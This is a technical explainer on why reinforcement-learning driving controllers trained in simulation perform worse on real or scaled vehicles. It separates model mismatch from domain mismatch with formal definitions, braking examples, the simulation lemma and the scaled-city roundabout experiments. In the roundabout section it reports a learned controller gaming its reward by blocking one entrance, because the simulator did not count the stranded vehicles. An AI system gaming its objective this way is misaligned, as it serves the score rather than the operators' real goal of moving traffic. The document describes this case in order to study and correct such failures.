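# Model mismatch and domain mismatch in controllers trained in simulation

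## How a controller is trained in simulation and put on a real vehicle

A controller, or policy, is a function that turns inputs such as speed and distance into commands such as acceleration or steering. In research on automated driving, the function is often a neural network, and engineers usually train it in a simulator before putting it on a real vehicle. A controller that drives well in simulation may drive much worse on the road. *Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) names two causes: model mismatch, in which the real vehicle responds to a command differently from the simulated one, and domain mismatch, in which the controller receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

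### One control cycle

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruise controller designed to damp stop-and-go waves on Interstate 24 near Nashville. These waves are bands of braking that travel backward through dense traffic. The controller's cycle is easy to follow because it controls only acceleration.

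At the start of the cycle, sensors supply the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the bumper-to-bumper gap. Software adds the car's own speeds over the last half second, two gap thresholds, and target speeds for the present position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. The target speeds come from a traffic data service whose figures are about three minutes old. The software rescales these inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and passes them to a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 units each. The network outputs one number, an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s².

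Two rules can override that number before it reaches the car. The first is a failsafe that applies the maximum permitted braking if the estimated time to collision falls to six seconds or less. The estimate deliberately exaggerates the car's own speed, so two cars both travelling at 30 m/s must stay more than 30 m apart. The second rule makes the car accelerate when the gap exceeds 120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. Anyone inspecting a log of the drive therefore has to know whether a recorded command came from the network or from one of these rules.

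The actuators, here the engine and the brakes, then carry out the command. The car's speed changes, the other drivers react, and the sensors measure the new situation. Engineers call this closed-loop operation, meaning that each command alters the next input. If the controller's command makes the car brake a little too late, the next gap it has to respond to is a little too short.

### States, observations and rewards

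The standard mathematical description of such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process. A *state* is the true condition of the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment. An *action* is a command. The *transition function*, P(next state | state, action), gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given these two, earlier history doesn't change the probabilities. An *observation function* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and a *reward* is a number that scores each step.

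"Partially observable" means that the controller's observations don't give it the full state. On a highway the state includes the position and speed of every car nearby, the grip of the road and the condition of the brakes, but the cruise controller observes only one neighboring car and some old traffic data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ideal controller would keep a probability distribution over the possible states and update it from past actions and observations. In practice designers usually replace that distribution with a compact list of features drawn from the raw sensor readings. If the sensors delivered the full state without noise, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard on a road, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

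The reward expresses what the designers want. For the cruise controller, Lichtlé and colleagues subtract four penalties at each step:

- 0.06 times the average rate of fuel use of the car and the 24 simulated vehicles behind it
- 0.02 times the square of the acceleration
- 0.6 whenever the gap lies outside the range that the two override rules allow
- 0.005 times the gap in seconds, to discourage needlessly long gaps (this one applies only above 1 m/s and beyond 10 m)

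The penalties on the gap are there for a reason. A controller that had only to save fuel could do so by stopping.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller so that it collects more reward. The quantity to raise is the expected sum of rewards over a drive,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Lichtlé and colleagues use γ = 0.999, so a reward 50 decisions ahead still carries about 95 percent of its weight.

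The controller learns by trial and error. During training, the network's output is partly random, so the controller tries slightly different accelerations in similar situations. The training program runs many drives, records the observations, actions and rewards, and adjusts the network's weights to make actions followed by high total reward more likely. It then discards these drives and runs new ones. Algorithms that work this way are called policy gradient methods. The two used in the driving work described here, Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal Policy Optimization, limit how much the policy can change in one update, because a large change can ruin a working controller. The training distribution describes which observations occur across all these drives and how often.

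This takes a great deal of driving. Lichtlé and colleagues ran 2,500 rounds of updates, each based on about a hundred simulated drives of 50 seconds, for a total of well over a hundred days of driving. The computation took about six hours on 90 processors. A real car would have needed all of those days, along with fuel, a safety driver and a stretch of congested highway. The controller would also have made the many early mistakes of trial-and-error learning on a real road. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives the scarcity of real data and the consequences of harmful actions as the main reasons this kind of learning stays largely inside simulators.

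### What a driving simulator can get wrong

A simulator approximates the real transition and observation functions. A driving simulator approximates at least five things, and each approximation can be wrong independently of the others.

The simulator's model of vehicle dynamics computes motion from quantities such as mass, inertia and friction, which are hard to measure exactly and change with load, wear and temperature. The simulator also advances in discrete time steps (0.1 s in the highway simulator), and the small errors from each step can accumulate.

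Actuators are another source of mismatch. Da and colleagues note that most simulators let an action take effect instantly, while mechanical parts add delay. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that the simulated car immediately reaches the acceleration commanded by their acceleration-based highway controller. Real actuators have lag, dead zones in which a small command does nothing, and limits on how fast their output can change. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, there are usually further layers of control software between the policy and the motor, often in the manufacturer's closed firmware, with filters and rate limits that the policy's designer may not know about.

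Simulated sensors tend to have too little noise or noise that is too simple, often Gaussian with a fixed variance. Real sensor errors depend on the situation and persist from one reading to the next, and real readings arrive late.

Jang, Remer and colleagues point out that even a slight discrepancy in road geometry can place a vehicle on the wrong road segment in the controller's inputs, which may change the command abruptly. Designers also leave some details out of the simulation on purpose. For example, the highway simulator has a single lane during training, and its fuel model treats the road as flat.

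The last component is the simulated behavior of other people. Most simulated drivers follow a fixed rule, and a learned controller adapts to that rule as readily as to the rest of its environment. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well by exploiting its simulator's inaccuracies, including those in simulated human behavior.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The rule in both the roundabout and the highway work is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out for single-lane traffic. It computes a driver's acceleration from three quantities: the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv, which is the driver's own speed minus that of the car in front. In the form that the driving studies use, it reads

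acceleration = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)² ],

with the desired gap

d = s₀ + max( 0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)) ).

Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, list these suggested values for the parameters:

| Symbol | Meaning | Suggested value |
|---|---|---|
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking deceleration | 1.67 m/s² |
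| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| T | desired time headway to the car in front | 1.6 s |
| s₀ | minimum gap at standstill | 2 m |
| δ | exponent that shapes how acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 |

On an empty road, s is very large, so the formula's last term is negligible and the driver accelerates until v reaches v₀. Behind another car, the last term produces braking that grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap. The term with Δv makes the driver brake early when approaching a slower car.

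When both cars travel at 20 m/s, the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.6 = 34 m, but the simulated driver settles at about 36 m, where the two tendencies cancel. If the car in front then slows by 2 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 52 m and the simulated driver brakes at roughly 0.9 m/s².

Researchers choose the parameters to suit their purpose. Lichtlé and colleagues picked values that make the model unstable below 18 m/s, so a small disturbance grows as it passes from car to car, as in real congestion. Jang, Remer and colleagues set the headway to 1 s, added random disturbances to the acceleration, and drew each driver's desired speed from a normal distribution around the speed limit.

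Treiber and colleagues compared the IDM with congestion on German freeways and qualitatively reproduced all the observed patterns using identical simulated vehicles. They add that closer quantitative agreement would require different types of driver. This supports using the IDM to represent human drivers in bulk traffic, but it is much weaker evidence of how the particular person following an automated car will respond when that car opens an unusually long gap.

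The formula also gives unrealistic results for some starting positions. Albeaik and colleagues show that a stationary driver who is closer than s₀ to the car in front gets a negative acceleration and rolls backward. With the suggested values and a gap of 1.5 m, the formula yields about −0.6 m/s². Such positions can occur after lane changes and at on-ramps. Common traffic simulators, including SUMO, which the roundabout work used, clip these values. The simulation then runs without trouble, but its drivers no longer follow the published model exactly, so reproducing the training traffic requires the code as well as the parameter table.

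### From the simulator to the vehicle

After training, engineers can copy the network to the vehicle and leave its weights unchanged, which is called zero-shot transfer. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the controller continues to learn from real driving, with the expense and risk that the simulator was meant to avoid. Zero-shot transfer is therefore most attractive where mistakes are dangerous, but it requires the controller to handle the simulator's inaccuracies from the first second of driving.

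One way to prepare a controller for a real vehicle is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator during training rather than use one best guess for each quantity. They might change the vehicle's mass, the brake delay, the sensor noise or, for a controller that works from camera images, the lighting and textures. A controller that performs well across these variations is more likely to perform well in reality, which may resemble just another variation. The engineers do not need to know the true brake delay, though it helps if the range they simulate includes it. However, Da and colleagues report that heavy randomization can destabilize training and keep the controller from learning at all.

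Whatever shortfall is left goes by the name of the reality gap, the whole difference between a controller's performance in simulation and its performance in the real world:

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π).

Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap in this way, while Aljalbout and colleagues call the size of this difference the performance gap and use "reality gap" only for the differences between the two environments. The distinction matters because a controller can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the inaccuracies, so a small G does not prove that the simulator was accurate.

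Computing G requires the same measure of performance in simulation and on the real vehicle, which can be difficult to obtain. The cruise controller's reward, for example, includes the fuel use of 24 following vehicles, which a simulator can supply at every step but a test on a public highway ordinarily cannot. G is also a single figure for the entire loop of sensors, controller, actuators and traffic, so even a careful measurement can't distinguish a late brake from a misleading sensor reading when both raise G by the same amount.

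## What each mismatch is and where the line between them falls

Late braking and a misleading sensor reading need different repairs, so diagnosing a failed controller requires definitions that distinguish them. In *Simulation to Scaled City*, Jang and colleagues discuss model mismatch and domain mismatch together.

Their first example of domain mismatch is the color of a car. An automated vehicle may react wrongly to a color that its simulations did not include, because the controller has adapted too closely to its training to generalize beyond it. Another example is the slight error in road geometry mentioned earlier, which could make a traffic light change phase too early. In both examples the machinery carries out its command correctly, but the command is wrong. Their own simulation had a similar geometry error, as the entry roads of its roundabout had slightly different angles from those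 of the scale model on which they tested their controllers.

Neither idea was new. Researchers already used the term "model mismatch" for errors in simulated dynamics, and Müller, Koltun and colleagues had built a driving system around much the same separation in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018). Their policy receives no raw perceptual input, which protects it from some domain mismatch, and it does not deal directly with low-level vehicle dynamics, which protects it from some model mismatch. They trained it in simulation and used it to drive a 1/5-scale truck on two continents without fine-tuning.

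### Formal definitions

Let s be the true state, a the command, s′ the next state and o the controller's input. Model mismatch exists where

P_real(s′ | s, a) ≠ P_sim(s′ | s, a)

for states and commands that the simulator covered during training.

For domain mismatch, let d_train be the training distribution and d_real the distribution of inputs on the real vehicle while the controller is driving. Domain mismatch exists when there is some set B of inputs for which

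d_real(B) > 0 while d_train(B) ≈ 0.

On the real vehicle, the controller receives inputs that were absent or very rare in training. How rare an input must be to count is a matter of judgment, and one that makes up a tiny share of a drive may still precede a crash.

Model mismatch depends only on the simulator and the vehicle. Installing a different controller doesn't change either transition function, although the new controller may operate in different parts of them. Domain mismatch also depends on the controller, because its commands help determine which inputs it receives next. For example, a controller that keeps a long gap to the vehicle ahead may never encounter an emergency that a more aggressive controller encounters every day.

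Some model mismatch is always present. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) describes an accurate model of a real car's dynamics as infeasible. Model mismatch therefore matters when it is large enough to change the outcome of a drive. Likewise, domain mismatch may be too small to matter. For example, a network trained on closing speeds of up to 5 m/s may brake perfectly well at 6 m/s.

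### A braking example

A car is travelling at 15 m/s, 45 m from the back of a stopped queue. The controller can command a deceleration of at most 3 m/s². In the simulator, holding that command stops the car in 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m, which leaves 7.5 m to spare.

There is model mismatch if the real brakes act half a second late and deliver only 2.4 m/s². The car then covers 7.5 m before it begins to slow down and needs another 46.9 m to stop, for a total of 54.4 m, so it hits the queue at about 6.7 m/s. The command was right for the simulated car, and the controller could not have commanded harder braking. A controller trained with the real brakes would have started braking at least 9.4 m earlier.

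For an example of domain mismatch, suppose instead that the brakes match the simulator exactly, but every training drive took place in moving traffic, with closing speeds of no more than 5 m/s. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² is enough in those drives, because it removes a closing speed of 5 m/s within 12.5 m. When the controller then approaches a stopped queue at 15 m/s, it again commands 1 m/s². The car needs at least 2.5 m/s² to stop in time, so it hits the queue at about 11.6 m/s.

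| | Simulated car | Late, weak brakes | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded deceleration | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Delay before braking | none | 0.5 s | none |
| Actual deceleration | 3 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 37.5 m | 54.4 m | 112.5 m |
| Result | stops 7.5 m short | hits queue at 6.7 m/s | hits queue at 11.6 m/s |

The two kinds of collision look much alike, so an engineer has to compare the commanded deceleration with the actual one to tell them apart. With late, weak brakes, the controller gave the right command, but the vehicle slowed later and less than commanded. With narrow training, the vehicle slowed as commanded, but the command itself was wrong.

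### How model mismatch leads to domain mismatch

The simulated car stops 7.5 m from the queue, but the car with late, weak brakes passes that point at 9 m/s. If the simulated cars always stop in time, a 7.5 m gap with a closing speed of 9 m/s never occurs in training, so the model mismatch has produced an input outside the training distribution.

A controller that learns by trial and error may well have encountered this combination early in training, when it still drove badly. But policy gradient methods discard old drives, and such near-collisions disappear from new drives as the controller improves. Later updates can then change the network's response to these near-collisions without any penalty.

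In this example the unfamiliar input makes no difference, because stopping from 9 m/s within 7.5 m would take 5.4 m/s², far more than the controller can command. With more room, the input can determine whether the car hits the queue. Suppose the same car begins braking 60 m from the queue. Even with its late, weak brakes, it would stop with 5.6 m to spare if the controller held its command. After 37.5 m, however, where the simulated car is already at rest, the real one is still moving at 9 m/s with 22.5 m to go. If the controller responds badly to this unfamiliar input by reducing the commanded deceleration to 1 m/s², and the brakes still respond half a second late and deliver 80 percent of the command, the car hits the queue at about 5.6 m/s. The brakes alone would not have caused this collision, but the controller would never have received the unfamiliar input if they had worked properly.

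An engineer who looks only at the last second before such a crash will find an input unlike anything in training. Retraining on a wider range of inputs would help, but the brakes would still respond late and weakly.

Domain mismatch can also expose model mismatch. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of vehicle motion that is suitable for planning only while lateral acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tire and road and g is gravitational acceleration. With μ = 0.8, that limit is about 4 m/s². If an unfamiliar input causes a controller to steer too sharply, the car can exceed the limit within which such a model is reliable. The model's error beyond that limit may have been harmless in ordinary driving, and matters only because the wrong command took the car there.

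### The simulation lemma

The braking example contains one large error in the dynamics. Small errors at every step can do comparable damage, and the simulation lemma bounds that damage. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the original bound and a tighter one.

The lemma compares the same policy in two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, which can represent the simulator and the real world. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. For every state, the absolute differences between the two processes' probabilities of each possible next state add up to at most ε. If ε = 0.02, at most 1 percent of the probability is in the wrong place, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

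For a drive of H steps with identical reward functions and no discounting, the original lemma states that

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ εH(H − 1) / 4,

where V is the expected total reward. The limit grows with the square of the drive's length because there are H chances to make an error, and each error can spoil all the reward that remains. Lobel and Parr replace it with

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ H − (2/ε) [ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^H ].

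Their proof tracks the probability that the two processes have in common. After one step, they share at least 1 − ε/2 of it, and after t steps at least (1 − ε/2)^t. The shared part earns the same reward in both processes, so only the rest can cause a difference. The original proof in effect adds a fresh error at each step without noticing when the misplaced probability exceeds the total available. For ε = 0.02, the two limits are:

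| Steps in the drive | Largest possible reward | Original limit on the difference | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

At 0.1 s per step, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. A simulator that assigns 99 percent of the probability correctly at every step can overestimate the reward for those ten seconds by 36.6 points out of 100.

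Lobel and Parr construct a pair of processes that reaches this limit. In driving terms, the simulated car drives on forever and earns 1 point per step. The real car does the same but has a 1 percent chance of crashing at each step, after which it earns nothing. Over 100 steps, the real car can expect 63.4 points, compared with 100 for the simulated car. This small error lowers the total so much because a crash cannot be undone, whereas a car that drifts slightly and then corrects itself loses far less.

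With discounting, the original lemma's bound can be too loose to be useful. The highway controller's discount factor is 0.999, so with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 1,000. For ε = 0.02, the original lemma limits the difference to 9,990, which is larger than any possible difference, and the sharper version limits it to about 909.

These limits apply to one policy run in two environments. Training in an inaccurate simulator can also produce the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the simulator, when run in the real world, falls short of the best real-world policy by at most twice the single-policy limit.

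The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* go further and give an exact expression for the difference. When the reward functions are identical, it reads

J_real(π) − J_sim(π) = γ Σ d(s, a) [ E_real V_sim(s′) − E_sim V_sim(s′) ].

Here d(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the real system visits state s and takes action a, and V_sim(s′) is the reward the policy would collect in the simulator from s′ onward. The bracket compares the average of V_sim over the real next states with its average over the simulated ones. An error in the dynamics therefore matters only where the real vehicle goes, and only if it leads to better or worse states. Ending up half a meter too far forward hardly matters on an empty road but matters a great deal behind a stopped truck. Engineers who check the simulator's accuracy only in the states that simulated drives visit may therefore miss the errors that matter.

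The lemma has two limitations for driving. It assumes that the controller receives the full state, so it covers model mismatch but not errors in the inputs. Its measure of error also works poorly for cars. If the simulator predicts a single exact position for the next step and the real car ends up a centimeter away, the two distributions don't overlap, ε takes its maximum value of 2, and the limit becomes nearly the whole possible reward. Lobel and Parr point to work by Asadi and colleagues (2018) on smooth transition functions, which bounds how errors grow over several steps. The simulation lemma explains why a simulator with small errors can mislead over a long drive, but it is not practical for predicting how a particular car will perform.

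### Border cases

Some discrepancies are hard to classify, so it helps to check the vehicle and the controller separately. If the next state differs from what the simulator would have produced from the same true state and command, there is model mismatch. If the controller's input was unlike its training inputs, or described the true state less accurately than they did, there is domain mismatch. The accuracy condition is not part of the formal definition, but it is needed to account for sensor errors.

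**Sensor noise.** Jang and colleagues count imperfect sensing as domain mismatch. This fits the formal definition when noise produces readings that the simulated sensors never gave, but a false reading can also match one from training. Suppose a car approaches the queue at 15 m/s while its speed sensor reads 12 m/s, a reading the controller received many times in training. The controller commands braking of 1.6 m/s², just enough to stop in time from 12 m/s. The brakes work, but if the controller holds that command, the car hits the queue at 9 m/s.

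The oddity appears only over several readings, when the gap shrinks faster than the reported speed allows, so a check that examines one reading at a time will miss it. It makes sense to keep this case under domain mismatch, because the command was wrong for the true state and the input side is what needs fixing.

**Latency.** A late actuator is a model mismatch, as in the braking example. A late sensor is a domain mismatch, because the vehicle responds to each command as it did in the simulator but the controller works from old information. At 15 m/s, a reading that is half a second old makes the queue seem 7.5 m farther away than it is. A half-second delay in the brakes can produce the same motion, since the car also travels 7.5 m too far before braking. To tell the two apart, an engineer needs to know when the sensor took each measurement, when the controller issued each command and when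 the brakes responded.

If an actuator takes half a second to act on a command, the next state depends on commands the controller has already sent. The state must therefore include those pending commands, or the process is no longer a Markov decision process.

**Road geometry.** An error that places a car on the wrong road segment in the controller's inputs is a domain mismatch. An error in the road's slope is a model mismatch because it changes the car's motion. A 3 percent downhill grade reduces the car's braking by about 0.3 m/s² unless its lower-level control system compensates. A single map error can cause both mismatches.

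The state includes the surrounding vehicles, so the transition function includes how their drivers react. If the simulated driver behind the automated car follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the real one does not, there is model mismatch, even if the automated car's own brakes and engine match the simulator perfectly.

For this reason it is useful to split the transition function into two parts, as Li and colleagues do:

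P(s′ | s, a) = P(next surroundings | surroundings, own car) × P(next state of own car | own car, a).

Weak brakes change only the part that describes the car, and unexpected driving by other people changes only the part that describes the surroundings. The split assumes that the surroundings respond to the car's state and not directly to its command. Brake lights are an exception, because the driver behind can react to them before the car has slowed noticeably.

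Other drivers can cause domain mismatch too. A single-lane simulator gives zero probability to a car cutting in from the next lane. If a real car cuts in 20 m ahead at the same speed, the controller receives an ordinary input and can respond sensibly, but a cut-in at 8 m with a closing speed of 6 m/s may produce an input that never occurred in training.

**Safety overrides.** If the real vehicle has a safety rule that replaces some commands and the simulator lacked it, those commands will not have the same effect as they did in simulation. This counts as model mismatch even though every mechanical part works as intended.

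### Other classifications

Aljalbout and colleagues attribute the reality gap to dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. They also define two quantities that resemble the two mismatches. The dynamics gap is the difference between the simulated and real transition functions, averaged over the real system's states and commands. The perception gap is the average difference between simulated and real sensor readings for the same true state.

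The dynamics gap is close to model mismatch, except that it includes errors in states the simulator never visited. The perception gap is much narrower than domain mismatch. In the example with narrow training, the real sensors report the closing speed of 15 m/s just as the simulated ones would have, so the perception gap is zero. The simulated brakes match the real ones exactly, so the dynamics gap is also zero. The car still hits the queue, but an engineer who measured only the two gaps from Aljalbout and colleagues would find nothing wrong with it. They do recognize a related problem under system design, noting that the way a simulator resets between drives can create combinations of states and actions unlike those in real use.

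*Crossing The Gap* (2020) also separates differences in the transition function from differences in the observation function, and gives a good reason. A controller should adapt to changes in the dynamics but remain unaffected by changes in how the same state appears to its sensors. It should brake earlier when the brakes are weak, but give the same command whatever the color of the car ahead. An unfamiliar closing speed fits neither description, because the dynamics haven't changed, yet a controller that ignored the new speed would crash. Domain mismatch therefore includes both novelties the controller should ignore and novelties it must respond to, and a correction that teaches it to ignore color could be harmful if applied to speed.

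*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) makes a similar division in practice. Its formal problem assumes that simulation and reality have the same states, actions and rewards and differ only in their transitions. The paper treats the difference between simulated and real camera images separately, in experiments with a small robot called a Duckiebot.

In *Sim2Signal*, a paper on traffic signal control, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) make a finer division, into observation, action, transition and reward gaps. They train controllers in one simulator and test them in a second environment that stands in for reality, which lets them introduce one gap at a time. The table compares how the schemes classify borderline cases.

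| Discrepancy | Model or domain mismatch | Aljalbout and colleagues | Al Rafi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | domain | perception | observation |
| Late sensor readings | domain | perception | not among the tests |
| Late actuator | model | actuation | action |
| Rule that blocks a command | model | system design | action |
| Road geometry | either | dynamics or perception | same in both environments |
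| Other drivers' behavior | model | dynamics | transition |
| Real objective differs from the training reward | neither | system design | reward |

The last row shows a failure that neither mismatch covers. A controller may receive familiar inputs, and the vehicle may respond exactly as in simulation, but the training reward may have left out something the operators care about. Al Rafi and colleagues test this by training signal controllers on their usual reward and then scoring them on emissions, safety or fairness.

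Their results also show that a gap's category is a poor guide to its severity. Delayed signal changes and rules that forbade certain signal changes are both action gaps, but the delays caused the largest median loss of any group of tests, while the rules caused some of the smallest. The delays lasted 20 to 60 seconds, so the sizes of these losses are little help in estimating the effect of a car's brakes responding half a second late.

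Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "domain". In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), the simulator is one domain and the real robot another, so a difference in friction or mass is a difference between domains. Li and colleagues also treat changes in vehicle dynamics as domain shifts, along with changes in weather and lighting. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the confusion to separate research communities. Work on transfer from simulation to reality grew out of control problems, while domain adaptation methods grew out of classification tasks, such as labeling photographs, and most were not designed for a target that moves and responds to commands.

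Other authors use "model mismatch" more narrowly. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (2022) lists model mismatch, noise and actuation delays as separate causes of poor transfer. This report counts an actuation delay as one form of model mismatch.

The term "domain randomization" uses the wider meaning of "domain", so it covers both varying car colors, which prepares a controller for domain mismatch, and varying brake delays, which prepares it for model mismatch. An engineer who reads that a controller was trained with domain randomization still has to find out which quantities the simulator varied.

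## The scaled-city roundabout experiments

Jang and colleagues added random noise to both the inputs and the commands of their controller during training. They then ran it, with no further training, on the University of Delaware's Scaled Smart City, a 1:25-scale model town with robotic cars. The same team ran a second roundabout experiment, which Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues reported in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019, revised 2020). Random noise helped in the first experiment but hurt in the second. Together, the experiments test the idea that noise on the commands prepares a controller for model mismatch and noise on the inputs prepares it for domain mismatch.

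### The simulated roundabout and the physical one

Two groups of cars approach a single-lane roundabout, one from the north and one from the west, and both leave by the western exit. The western group makes a U-turn, so its path merges with the northern group's. A trained neural network sets the acceleration of each group's leader. The cars behind the leader represent human-driven cars and follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

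One network controls both leaders. Its inputs are:

- the position and speed of each leader, and the gaps to the vehicles in front of it and behind it
- the distance and speed of the six vehicles closest to the roundabout at each entrance
- the number of vehicles waiting at each entrance
- the position and speed of every vehicle in the roundabout

Jang and colleagues chose these inputs because loop detectors in the road, cameras and radio links between vehicles could supply them on real streets.

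In the simulator, a leader carries out every command instantly and exactly. Its next speed is

v(t + Δt) = v(t) + aΔt,

where a is the commanded acceleration and Δt is 1 s. The only restriction is that the speed must stay between zero and the speed limit. Engineers call such a vehicle a double integrator, because integrating the command once gives its speed and integrating again gives its position. The model has no delay, friction or mass. With a time step of a full second, it also has no natural way to represent a delay of half a second.

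The robotic cars have delay, friction and mass. *Demonstration of a Time-Efficient Mobility System Using a Scaled Smart City* (Beaver, Chalaki and colleagues, 2019) describes the testbed as physical hardware with noise, disturbances and communication delays. Overhead cameras track the cars, and a central computer calculates each car's speed from its changing position. The computer also runs the controllers and converts the accelerations they output into target speeds for the cars to match.

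This arrangement keeps some mismatches small. The cameras locate each car to within a millimeter, equivalent to 2.5 cm at full scale, which is far more accurate than the position readings of most real vehicles. Tracking a target speed can compensate for a weak motor, but not for a delay. The "human" cars are robots that follow almost the same formula as in training, so neither experiment shows how the controllers would perform among real drivers.

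### Holding one group back

Jang and colleagues rewarded the controller for keeping all the traffic moving. With n vehicles travelling at speeds vᵢ and a maximum speed v_max of 15 m/s, the reward at each step is

r = max( v_max√n − √( Σ(vᵢ − v_max)² ), 0 ) / (v_max√n) − 1.5 × (vehicles at a standstill) − (vehicles at or below 0.3 m/s).

The first term is 1 when every vehicle travels at the maximum speed and 0.5 when they all travel at half of it. Each stopped vehicle counts in both penalties and subtracts 2.5 points, more than the first term can add. Without these penalties, the controller exploited a flaw in the simulation. It blocked one entrance so that traffic from the other could move very fast, and the vehicles stuck outside did not lower its score because the simulator did not count them until they had entered.

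With the penalties in place, the controller learned to hold the western group back. The western leader slows early, the northern group merges ahead of it, and the western leader then accelerates sharply. In the baseline, where every car follows the IDM, the northern cars cut off the western group and force it to slow abruptly. Ramp metering, which uses signals at highway on-ramps, serves a similar purpose.

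Jang and colleagues trained one network with noise and one without. Training took 100 rounds of 20,000 one-second steps, or about 23 days of simulated driving. The noisy training started badly and took longer, but ended at almost the same reward. The final rewards in simulation therefore did not predict how differently the two networks would behave on the testbed.

### Gaussian noise on inputs and commands

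At every step of the noisy training, the program added separately drawn Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, to each input and each command. For the commands, the standard deviation was 0.1 m/s², a tenth of the maximum acceleration or braking of 1 m/s².

The program rescales the inputs before adding the noise, so the same 0.1 corresponds to different physical errors. It is 1.5 m/s for speeds, about 7 to 9 m for distances from the entrances, and between one and two vehicles for queue lengths. For the leaders' own positions and gaps it is 44.3 m, more than a thousand times the error of the cameras. Jang and colleagues say that uncertainty this large produces a controller that "plays it safe".

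For the test, the researchers placed four cars near the western entrance and three near the northern one, then released them in a fixed order. The table gives the results in the scale model's units.

| Controller of the two leaders | Average speed | Average time | Maximum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (IDM) | 0.26 m/s | 15.71 s | 23.99 s |
| Trained without noise | 0.22 m/s | 15.68 s | 20.62 s |
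| Trained with noise | 0.23 m/s | 14.81 s | 18.68 s |

The controller trained with noise cut the average travel time by almost 6 percent and the maximum by 22 percent. It held the western group back in every trial, and Jang and colleagues saw no dangerous driving. The controller trained without noise left the average unchanged but reduced the maximum by 14 percent. Its main failing was that it sometimes held the western group back for too long and sometimes let only part of that group through before the northern cars cut in. It also caused collisions, some of which grew into pile-ups.

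The times for each learned controller are averages over only three trials, and the baseline had a single trial. The gain in average time is 0.9 s, but the published table doesn't show how much the times varied between trials. Both learned controllers lowered the average speed, so the benefit appears in travel times but not in speeds.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the test was limited. The cars started from the same positions in every run, so almost all the variation came from the cars' motion and the randomness built into the controller's output. The controller had not encountered these exact starting positions in training, though, so it did face something new.

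Each condition had only one network, so the effect of noise also can't be separated from chance variation between training runs. Repeating the training would produce a different network, which might transfer better or worse.

### Why the noise might have helped

According to Jang and colleagues, noise on the commands prevents the controller from relying on the simulator's exact response. A controller that has learned to drive when its accelerations differ slightly from its commands can handle the model mismatch caused by a real car's delay, friction and mass in the same way.

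"Simulation to Scaled City" suggests that adding noise to the training inputs may help with domain mismatch. The testbed may produce inputs that the noiseless simulator doesn't, and random errors spread the training inputs over a larger region, which may then include the real ones. The paper adds that a controller trained on noisy inputs has to learn to filter out noise, which may help with real sensors.

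The argument about commands has a weakness, because random errors partly cancel and many actuator errors do not. Suppose a controller commands braking of 0.5 m/s² for ten seconds, but the car delivers only 0.4 m/s² and ends up going 1 m/s too fast. The Gaussian noise in training adds a new error every second, and after ten seconds the resulting speed error has a standard deviation of only 0.32 m/s. An excess of 1 m/s arises by chance in about one ten-second stretch out of 1,300. Training with this noise therefore gives the controller almost no practice with brakes that are consistently too weak.

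Unlike independent noise, actuator delay causes errors that depend on when the command changes. The delay has no effect while the command stays constant and causes the largest error just after a change.

The argument about inputs is sounder, but adding noise widens the training distribution only around situations the simulator already produces. In the earlier example of a controller trained only in moving traffic, noise of 1.5 m/s on a closing speed of 5 m/s would rarely produce a reading of 15 m/s. When it did, the true closing speed would still be about 5 m/s, so the controller would learn to brake gently at that reading.

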